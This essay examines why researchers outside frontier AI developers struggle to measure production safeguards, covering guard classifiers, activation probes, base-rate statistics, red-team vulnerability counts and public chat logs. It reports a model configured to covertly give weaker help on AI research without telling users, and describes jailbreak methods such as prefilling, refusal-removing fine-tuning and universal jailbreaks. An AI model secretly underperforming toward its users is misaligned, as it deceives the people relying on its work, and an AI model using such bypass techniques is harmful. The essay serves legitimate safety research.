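# Why Research on Production AI Safeguards Is Hard to Do Outside Frontier Developers

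## What are production safeguards, and which parts of them can outsiders see?

A production safeguard is a defence that operates around an AI model while customers use it. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable models and sell access to them through chat applications and an API, a programming interface that other businesses use to build products. They run software between the customer and the model to screen requests and answers, monitor accounts over time and block some of those accounts. Guard models do much of the screening. These are classifiers, often language models themselves, that judge whether a prompt or an answer breaks a policy. The safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from getting help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems.

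Model-level alignment, by contrast, changes the model's own behaviour, mainly through training. Developers rely on both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the company released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, describes refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and investigation of misuse after it happens. An outside researcher, meaning an academic, nonprofit or independent researcher whom the developer does not employ, usually encounters all of these as a customer would, by entering a prompt and seeing the response.

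### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a security engineer asks Astra for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that a flaw in her company's software is real. Defenders write these programs to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers also write them.

The safeguards the engineer encounters depend first on her account and then on what she writes. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept requests in its ordinary configuration and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for verified defenders. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI uses a model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests, along with monitors that take in more context. The engineer knows whether she has applied for trusted access, but she does not know how OpenAI rates her. The system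 card mentions "a variety of signals" without listing them.

Next, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower language model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. The engineer may notice only a delay. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about extra checks does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation. The engineer cannot see the taxonomy, the scores or the route her request took.

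The model may also refuse a request itself because it was trained to. The engineer sees this as an ordinary answer that says no. OpenAI can switch off the surrounding layers and measure these trained refusals alone. On its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary customer always faces all the layers together and has to guess which one stopped her.

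If the model starts to answer, more classifiers check the answer as it is generated. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each word. When these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text while a second check determines whether to block it or let it continue. Anthropic gives its API customers more information. When a classifier blocks a request, the customer receives a normal response marked "refusal". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that another field names the policy area, and that the customer can then send the request to another Claude model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that if the block comes partway through an answer, the stream ends with the same marker. Customers don't see the classifier's score, so they can't tell whether a small rewording would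 have changed the result.

Astra has another monitor to catch the model itself doing something its user never authorised. It checks the model's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task. In ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), the user may be able to review the action and resume the task, but through the API the task stops. OpenAI concedes that this monitor can miss things and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

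Safeguards can operate without any signal to users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one paragraph of its 319-page system card disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the protest from researchers that led the company to reverse the policy within about a day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and ship sooner with few false alarms. This is a real engineering trade-off, but outsiders learned of the safeguard because Anthropic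 disclosed it, and it affected so little traffic that they might have taken a long time to discover it through use.

After an exchange ends, the engineer can read only her own history, while the developer can compare her history with other users'. This matters because, according to OpenAI's threat model, a user can spread a harmful project over several sessions or accounts, with each step permissible on its own. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. Under some business customers' contracts, OpenAI retains no data, which leaves a gap in this monitoring, so OpenAI adds checks on each of their requests.

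A review may lead to closer monitoring, a stricter configuration, loss of the sensitive capabilities, or a ban. A business that builds on the API can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the others. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A user who thinks a block is mistaken can click a thumbs-down button, though this does not immediately lift checks on the account. They can also write to support, as OpenAI advises, with the request ID and a short description of the task. Users learn the results of their own complaints, but only OpenAI can count how often complaints succeed.

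### Thresholds, errors and base rates

A classifier of this kind gives each exchange a score, and the system flags exchanges that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also interrupts more harmless ones. The counts below are invented and assume a system that handles a million exchanges.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
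| Truly harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 420 | 999,480 | 999,900 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the system flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, 420 of 999,900, or about 0.042%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, 80 of 500, or 16%. Because harmless exchanges are so much more common, 84% of the flags are wrong even though the system flags only about one harmless exchange in 2,400.

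The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the system flags, rightly or wrongly: 500 in a million, or 0.05%. That happens to be the figure that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give for an Anthropic system on production traffic. Taken alone it settles little. Suppose that 600 of the million exchanges were harmful, and that the system flagged 480 of them along with 20 harmless ones. The flag rate would again be 0.05% and recall again 80%, but precision would be 96%. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

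flag rate = *r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)

This is one equation with three unknowns. An outsider could try to estimate *r* and *f* by writing their own attacks and harmless prompts, respectively, and then solve for *b*. In the table's example, though, ten thousand harmless prompts would set off about four flags, and estimating *f* at 0.05% instead of 0.042% would put the base rate at zero.

Published figures may also use different units. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as writing at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model. A session can hold many exchanges, so readers can't directly compare that figure with a flag rate per exchange. What counts as "truly harmful" also depends on a policy that the developer writes and revises. For example, Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 do some of the searching for software vulnerabilities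 that Fable 5's safeguards blocked.

To fill in such a table for a real system, a researcher would need three things that belong to the company. The classifiers and their thresholds determine which column an exchange falls in. The usage logs, which record what users ask and what the system answers, provide the totals and the ordinary harmless traffic. The enforcement records, which cover flagged accounts, reviews, bans and appeals, are the best evidence of which flags were right, although they also contain little about harmful users whom no one caught. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list interaction logs, incident reports and internal evaluation metrics among the data that only companies hold, and argue that independent verification of safety claims is nearly impossible without them. Their argument holds for claims about error rates on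 live traffic, because calculating those rates requires the company's data.

### Why some researchers bet on the system around the model

One reason to work on these defences is doubt about how deep safety training goes. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. Qi and colleagues found that safety training can produce apparent refusals by changing the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. Researchers measure this change at each position with the KL divergence, which is zero where two probability distributions agree. Between a safety-trained model and the same model without that training, the divergence is large at the start of the answer and small soon afterwards. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) tries to explain this finding. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through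 The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the pattern to the training process, in which early positions receive a strong learning signal that fades at later ones.

An attacker can exploit shallow training of this sort if he can write the first words of the model's answer, a trick known as prefilling. The model then continues from a point where its training made little difference. Attackers can also use fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples is enough to jailbreak an aligned model.

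Production safeguards rest on a bet that if training can be undone this easily, protection will have to come from the surrounding system. The best direct evidence for this is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which found that a model refused 14% of held-out jailbreak attempts by itself and over 95% with classifiers on its input and output. Those classifiers were fine-tuned language models, and the argument gives no reason to think their safety training goes deeper than that of the model they guard. Their position in the system protects them, because an attacker cannot prefill or retrain a classifier he does not hold, and the same text has to get past both the classifier and the model. OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt.

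The premise that trained refusals are shallow is open to dispute. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that repeating the assistant's start-of-turn marker midway through a harmful answer produces stronger refusals. This suggests that the model still detects the harm after it has stopped acting on it, which better methods might be able to use. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as normal in current models, but it describes a training method that spreads the effect over more of the output, in which the model assesses the request before committing to an answer. Astra's results also weigh against the premise. Without outer safeguards, it refused 98.2% of a fixed set of severe biological jailbreaks, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI built those prompts to defeat earlier models, and a set of prompts doesn't test prefilling or retraining.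 Still, trained refusals have clearly improved, and the case for this bet will probably change from one model to the next.

A more basic objection is that some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model with no classifier, account or log, and can fine-tune away its refusals. Production safeguards can therefore work only for models that the developer hosts, and their value depends on how far dangerous capabilities stay confined to those models.

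### Kinds of outsider

People outside the company have different levels of access. An academic typically has a paid account and the developer's public documents. Formal partnerships with developers exist, but Strauss and colleagues describe them as tightly constrained, with publication requiring the company's approval. A nonprofit may have no more access than an academic, or it may become an invited evaluator, which gets non-public access by agreement. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra. A few outsiders are embedded assessors, who work inside the company for a set period.

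Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, negotiate access as state bodies. A government can also be a privileged customer, but being allowed past a safeguard does not in itself show a customer how the safeguard works. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government was in the small group with full use of Astra's cyber capabilities, alongside companies that OpenAI declined to name.

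Paid contractors can see much more. Four private red-teaming firms, which attack a system at its owner's request, tested Astra through a special interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI says this let them probe weak points far more systematically than they could have with ordinary access. The firms give their attacks to OpenAI so that it can fix the weaknesses, and the public sees only OpenAI's account of the result, which is that they found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. OpenAI has not published the internal Safeguards Report, on which its leadership based the decision to launch, because it says parts of the report could help attackers.

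## What can be learned about a deployed classifier by querying it?

The firms that red-teamed Astra could see which stage of the safeguards stopped each attempt. An ordinary outside researcher has to infer from the reply whether a refusal came from a filter on the prompt, the model itself, a filter on the answer, or a stricter setting for the account. If it came from the account setting, the same prompt might work for someone else.

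### Working out which layer refused

Researchers who build the whole pipeline themselves can see which part of it stopped a prompt. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) put a filter called Jev in front of a language model and logged each prompt as an input block, a refusal by the model, an output block or an answer. On harmless prompts written to look dangerous, the filter blocked 24 and the model refused another 3. Someone who saw 27 refusals without knowing their source might well have blamed the model's training, but retraining the model could have removed at most 3.

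Researchers querying a commercial system depend on what the developer chooses to report. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that work inside companies, found three conventions for reporting that a filter had intervened. Anthropic's API returns a "refusal" marker with a category such as "cyber", OpenAI's fails the call with a message about cybersecurity risk, and Google's Gemini sends a fixed reply that mentions its filters. None of the three includes a score.

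Even knowing only that a classifier blocked a prompt is useful. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to six commercial models and logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals, because the study was looking for refusals that a different conversation might change, and nothing a user says in another turn can change a classifier's block.

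When no marker shows whether a refusal came from a classifier or the model, researchers try to infer the source from the wording. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts refusals into error messages, canned replies and generated text, and assumes that the first two come from a moderation layer. That is plausible, but a trained model can also repeat a stock phrase. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) compiled lists of refusal phrases by hand and found that request length explained 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in the first run.

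Automated refusal detection has its own errors. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) compared a phrase-matching detector with human labels on 200 responses, and the two agreed 80% of the time. That much error is tolerable when refusals are common, as they were in that sample, but not when they are rare. If a detector mistook 1% of ordinary answers for refusals, it would report about 1,000 false refusals in 100,000 harmless queries, while a classifier that flags 0.05% of those queries would block only 50.

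Results can also depend on the account used to query the model. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents through the account of an organisation that had not enrolled in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a cybersecurity warning appeared in 43 trials and ended 18 of them. An enrolled organisation might have got different numbers from the same model. The paper counts a task as failed if the provider declines to serve it. That makes sense for a customer deciding what to buy, but a researcher measuring what the model can do would have to exclude those trials.

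*EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles embedded in stories, reports that a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Counting the blocks as wrong answers would have ranked a strong model near the bottom.

### Changes between one query and the next

Even if a researcher has solved the attribution problem, a single query gives only one sample of the system's behavior, which may be different tomorrow or on the next attempt. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, developed a method for measuring how refusals affect users that relies on a deployed model sometimes refusing and sometimes answering nearly identical prompts. Jordan sent each refused prompt four more times and found between 9 and 144 prompts per model that drew both a refusal and some other reply.

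Repeating a prompt gives a weak clue about the source of a refusal. An input classifier should normally give the same result for the same text, whereas the model samples new words each time and any output filter checks those new words. Mixed results on an identical prompt therefore suggest that the input classifier isn't the source. They don't show whether the source is the model or the output filter, and the same pattern would appear if the developer changed a threshold between attempts.

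Developers change these systems, often without notice. Eight of the nine model identifiers Jordan used were not pinned to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the experiment will test whatever is deployed at the time. Pinning would fix the model, but not necessarily the classifiers around it. In *EnigmaForge*, the filter blocked Fable 5 on 206 of the 600 attempts and Fable 5.1 on 585. Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards target the same risky exchanges as before and allow somewhat more vulnerability research, but the puzzle results show that something else changed too. A researcher can't tell from outside whether Anthropic lowered a threshold or retrained a classifier.

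That jump was easy to see because it was very large, but smaller ones take many queries to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a false-positive rate had doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 47,000 harmless queries before the change and as many after it. She would also need to know roughly when the change happened.

### A classifier described in detail

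*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is a good test of whether a fuller description from the developer would solve these problems. It explains the design in enough detail to show what an outsider would be trying to recover.

The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while it writes. At each token *t*, the probe takes the activations from every layer, joins them into one long list of numbers ψ*ₜ*, and computes a score:

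*zₜ* = *W* · ψ*ₜ* + *b*

Here *W* is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. A moving average smooths the scores so that one odd token does not set off an alarm. When the smoothed score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned as a classifier. It reads the answer together with the prompt. The system then combines the two scores:

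final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A final score above a second threshold means a block.

The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score exchanges still in progress. An exchange that turns harmful near the end may have a harmless opening, and an ordinary training penalty would teach the probe to give such openings high scores. Training instead weighted each token's penalty in proportion to exp(*zₜ*), using scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that the highest-scoring tokens counted most. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange therefore adds a large penalty, while a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange adds almost none.

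Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. The finished system needed about a fortieth of the extra computation of an earlier version, which ran a Haiku-sized classifier on everything. This reduction gives developers a good reason to build more of their defences on activations, where customers can't observe them.

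An outsider can't rebuild the probe through a public interface because the interface returns text, while the probe reads the model's internal activations. The paper uses a probe on Gemma 3 27B as an example. This open model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations in each, or roughly 188,000 numbers for every token. The customer receives only the token, which many different internal states can produce.

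A researcher could collect blocked and unblocked exchanges and train a text classifier to imitate the verdicts. The copy might do well on prompts similar to those it was trained on. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and they use this to explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. A text-only copy would tend to miss whatever the probe contributes. The researcher couldn't isolate that contribution from the verdicts, because a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −3 combine to 0.3, and so do two scores of 0.3. The researcher could train a probe on an open model, but the probe's weights would fit only that model's activations.

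### What the published rates mean

For most of its tests, the team set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It then ran the finished system in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers scored real traffic but the results had no effect. In the month from 1 December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and the system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged. In live use, customers could not tell that the other 109 had gone to a second check.

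The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but the two figures measure different things and don't show a sevenfold improvement. Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and found that classifiers covering only chemical weapons raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.55. The 2026 figure is the share of individual queries refused over a month of traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of live traffic. The new system refuses about a third less than that, but slightly more than two intermediate designs in the same paper.

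The 2025 paper also drew its evidence of robustness and its evidence of usability from different systems. The prototype that withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of human red-teaming refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. The version with the 0.38% figure faced only automated attacks. The 2026 work is clearly better on this point because human red-teamers attacked the same design that ran in the shadow deployment.

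Anyone checking the results can find the architecture, the names of the underlying models, the formula for combining the scores, the training method and the red-teaming totals. Anthropic withholds the probe and classifier weights, the training data, the production thresholds, the traffic and the approximately 7,000 red-team exchanges on which the team compared its designs. Anthropic has a real security reason for withholding some of this, and Sharma and colleagues state that they left out details to protect the system.

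The paper's most important omission is one number, the system's precision on live traffic. The flag rate limits the false-positive rate to about 0.05%, since at worst every flag was wrong, but it doesn't determine the precision. An attacker would gain little from learning the precision, so withholding it is harder to justify than withholding the thresholds.

### How many harmless queries would it take?

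A researcher might try to measure the false-positive rate directly. Suppose that the true rate *p* is 0.05% and she wants a 95% interval no wider than 0.01 percentage points on either side, a margin *d* of 0.0001. The standard formula gives the number of harmless queries:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 3.84 × 0.0005 × 0.9995 / 0.0001² ≈ 192,000

She should expect about 96 flags, give or take 19.

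Money is not the main obstacle. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, according to Interconnects. If each prompt and each answer were 500 tokens long, the whole experiment would cost a little under $6,000. Long conversations would cost more, but many university groups could still afford them.

The prompts are a bigger difficulty. All 192,000 have to be harmless. If one in 10,000 were harmful and the system correctly flagged those prompts, the count would rise by 19, as much as the entire margin of error. The prompts also have to resemble what customers ask, because the false-positive rate on chemistry homework may be many times the rate on recipes. The formula also assumes that the same system handles every query under the same conditions, but a burst of automated queries from one account could lead the developer to tighten its safeguards for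 that account, or ban it, before the count was complete.

Coarser questions take far fewer queries to answer. If a classifier flags none of 6,000 harmless queries, its false-positive rate on queries of that kind is below 0.05% with 95% confidence. If a developer claimed a rate of 0.05% and the real rate were 1%, a thousand harmless queries would produce about ten flags, when at most one would be expected at the claimed rate. Outsiders can therefore catch a badly wrong claim in an afternoon, as long as they and the developer mean the same thing by "harmless queries".

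### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Rare events are a problem for the developer too. Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for ways past each classifier design, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. The table gives the counts from Cunningham and colleagues. The exchange classifier reads the prompt and answer together, while the older design judged them separately. The intervals are calculated from the counts with the exact Poisson method, which assumes that vulnerabilities are rare, independent events that occur at a steady rate.

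| System | Live refusal rate | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage, without probe | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Two-stage, with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

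The paper presents the exchange classifier as substantially more robust than the older design, with less than half the rate of vulnerabilities. But a count of two vulnerabilities is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing those bounds by 226,000 queries gives an interval that covers nearly all of the interval in the row above. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is not due to chance, so a direct comparison is fairer. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the 921,000 queries. If the two designs were equally strong, it would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The corresponding figure for the finished system against the older design is about 15%.

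The newer systems may still be better. The researchers had good technical reasons to expect an improvement, and red-teamers who spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the finished system found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a method that works on nearly every question in a domain). This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence of how much harder it is to break than the last one. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference as large as the one between the first two rows, testers would need around 2.2 million red-team queries against each system. Only Anthropic could arrange this, because customers can query only the version in service.

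The campaigns also differed in ways that more queries would not correct. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. The team doubts that this matters much, since it had earlier found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. Before testing the two-stage systems, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with marking guides. These changes probably made the later campaigns more thorough, which would strengthen the case for the newer designs. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

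Red-teaming can also mislead about where a weakness lies. During the 2025 programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the deployment software, which had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier correctly flagged the answer. An outsider with the same transcript would have concluded that the classifier had failed, and could have spent months trying to improve the wrong component.

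### A safeguard with no refusal to count

All of these methods start with a visible block. The short-lived safeguard introduced in June 2026 quietly weakened Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without producing any visible blocks.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. That wording names three ways the company could weaken the model's answers: altering the user's prompt before the model read it, using steering vectors (patterns added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction), or applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, mainly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used the model about as much as everyone else and bore the whole effect, around 30%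 of their requests would have received weakened answers. If they used it more heavily, the share would have been smaller. The average across all customers is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a group that studies how to train language models.

Researchers objected that this could contaminate their experiments without their noticing. *EnigmaForge* could report that its benchmark had hardly tested Fable 5.1 because the filter's 585 blocks were visible. Had the safeguard quietly weakened those answers instead, the results would have made the model look poor. In a study of whether AI assistance speeds up machine-learning research, the effect of hidden weakening would likewise look like a finding about AI assistance. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* adds the complaint that people had paid for a model that did not do what they expected.

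Customers could not have confirmed the safeguard by querying, because they could not turn it off. Suppose it lowered the success rate on some type of task from 80% to 70%. A researcher who could switch it on and off would need only about 290 graded tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Comparing Fable 5 with an older model, or with itself on differently worded tasks, would not show whether the safeguard had lowered its success rate or the tasks were simply harder for it. For the same reason, querying can't establish that a deployed model has no silent safeguards now.

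Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, explains that the company wanted some restriction because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Anthropic later said that its main targets were foreign adversaries, whom terms of service and account bans hardly deter. Anthropic hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard. This is a fair concern about querying in general, since a clear sign of each block helps an honest researcher measure a classifier but gives an attacker the same information.

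Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it already did for biology and cybersecurity. Within days the company switched to one and apologised for having made what it called "the wrong tradeoff", though it kept the restriction itself. A company spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. In the revised system card, Anthropic explains that it put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner and would work on precision afterwards. The visible version may therefore have caught more harmless requests than the hidden one, but the people affected could count them and complain.

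Even when a flagged request is visibly switched to another model, a researcher who doesn't log the switches will average two models' scores under one model's name. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. The API switches models only if the developer has opted into automatic fallback, and the response then records the switch. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and no one can turn it off, but the software emits an event each time.

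## What do usage data and enforcement records show that outsiders cannot reconstruct?

An outside researcher with an exact copy of a deployed classifier still could not tell how likely a flagged exchange is to be harmful, because that depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. For example, a service might handle 100 million exchanges a day, with a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of all exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that 0.05% flag rate for Anthropic's traffic; the other figures are invented. The table shows the results for two possible base rates of harmful exchanges.

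| | One exchange in 100,000 is harmful | One in 10 million is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges a day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Flags a day | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 9 |
| Wrong flags | 49,100 | 49,991 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 100 | 1 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 0.018% |
| False-positive rate | 0.0491% | 0.0500% |

The number of flags is the same in both columns, but the developer should handle them differently. At five minutes per flagged exchange, reading them all would keep about 520 reviewers busy every day. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, each reviewer will find one or two a day, which a company might well consider worth paying for. If one in 10 million is harmful, the average reviewer will find one every 58 working days and would struggle to keep reading carefully for that long. In that case, the developer would do better to put a second automated check in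 front of the reviewers.

Blocking every flagged exchange would interrupt about 55 harmless exchanges for each harmful one stopped at the higher base rate, and about 5,600 at the lower rate. A developer might accept the second ratio to stop help with a biological weapon, but would be unlikely to accept it to stop help with a phishing email. Automatically banning users after a single flag would be indefensible at either base rate, since at least 98% of the flags are wrong.

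Developers can do much better by looking at accounts instead of single exchanges. Suppose that the 900 correct flags come from 30 accounts with 30 flags each, and that the rest of the traffic comes from ten million accounts that each send ten messages a day. If false alarms are random, the expected number of harmless accounts with three flags in one day is less than one. A rule that sends accounts with three or more flags to a reviewer would produce about 30 cases, nearly all of them real. In practice, false alarms aren't random, because a chemistry teacher may set off the same classifier every day. A careful attacker will also spread his requests over many accounts. The value of the rule depends on how common such teachers and attackers are, which only someone with access to the company's logs can measure.

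An outsider would struggle to work out which column describes a real service, because the two false-positive rates differ by only about 0.0009 percentage points. Even a researcher who knew the flag rate and the recall exactly would need around 49 million harmless queries to have an 80% chance of telling the columns apart. An employee could draw 1,000 flags at random and read them in about two weeks. She would expect to find 18 harmful exchanges at the higher base rate and would most likely find none at the lower one.

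### Public chat logs

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known public substitute for a developer's logs. The researchers offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Users did not need an account, but they had to accept and then confirm an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data. The public version covers April 2023 to May 2024.

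LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large as WildChat but includes less information about users. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its conversations come from 25 models on two public sites: a demo of the open model Vicuna, and Chatbot Arena, where people compare models. ShareGPT is a smaller collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. The figures below are from Zhao and colleagues.

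| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 | 94,145 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.54 | 2.02 | 3.51 |
| Share of exchanges in English | 53% | 78% | 92% |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% | 3.08% | 0.16% |

WildChat, ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public collections of chatbot conversations, and none is a random sample of any company's customers. OpenAI's moderation tool, a public classifier for categories such as harassment and violence, flagged 38 times as large a share of messages in WildChat as in ShareGPT. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user messages it flagged in WildChat, and people who want sexual stories have a reason to prefer a free, anonymous service like WildChat's. Someone planning a serious crime has a reason to avoid a website that announces it will publish the conversation. WildChat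 therefore probably contains more mild abuse and less dangerous abuse than a random sample would.

The users and their interests are unusual as well. Judging by IP addresses, about a quarter of WildChat's users are in Russia and China, perhaps because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in either country. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% were classified as "assisting or creative writing". *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both large logs, found a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A filter for chemical weapons would presumably raise more false alarms on the chemistry conversations than on the Midjourney prompts, so a researcher's estimate of the error rate can depend on which log she uses.

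Developers have the same problem when they use these logs. Anthropic had set its older design and its exchange classifier to flag equal shares of WildChat, but the older design refused nearly twice as much live traffic as the exchange classifier. Anthropic could discover this difference because it had access to live traffic.

Public logs also go out of date. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that cannot be made public, and repeated the analysis on WildChat-4.8M, a later release, so that others could check it. After filtering, that release contained 2.5 million conversations and ran to July 2025. However, the number of daily conversations spikes hugely in the later months, and much of the added material is apparently not conversation, so the paper used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*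 (2026) still used the original 2023–24 data, and removed conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before drawing its sample of 100,000 transcripts. That suits a study of how ordinary conversations go wrong, but a safeguards researcher would want the conversations it removed.

Even if WildChat were perfectly representative, its roughly 2.6 million exchanges would include very few serious cases. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, it would contain about 26 harmful exchanges. If one in 10 million were, there would be a 77% chance that it contained none. If a researcher found 26 harmful exchanges and a classifier caught 23 of them, the 95% interval for the classifier's recall would run from 70% to 98%, so the classifier could be poor or excellent. To find those 26, the researcher would also have to read or screen all 2.6 million exchanges, and any screening tool would miss some harmful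 ones.

These logs are more useful for studying false alarms, because a weapons classifier should treat nearly everything in them as harmless. A researcher who needs 192,000 realistic harmless prompts to measure a false-positive rate could take them from WildChat, though they reflect what people asked much weaker models in 2023 and 2024.

### What developers publish about their traffic

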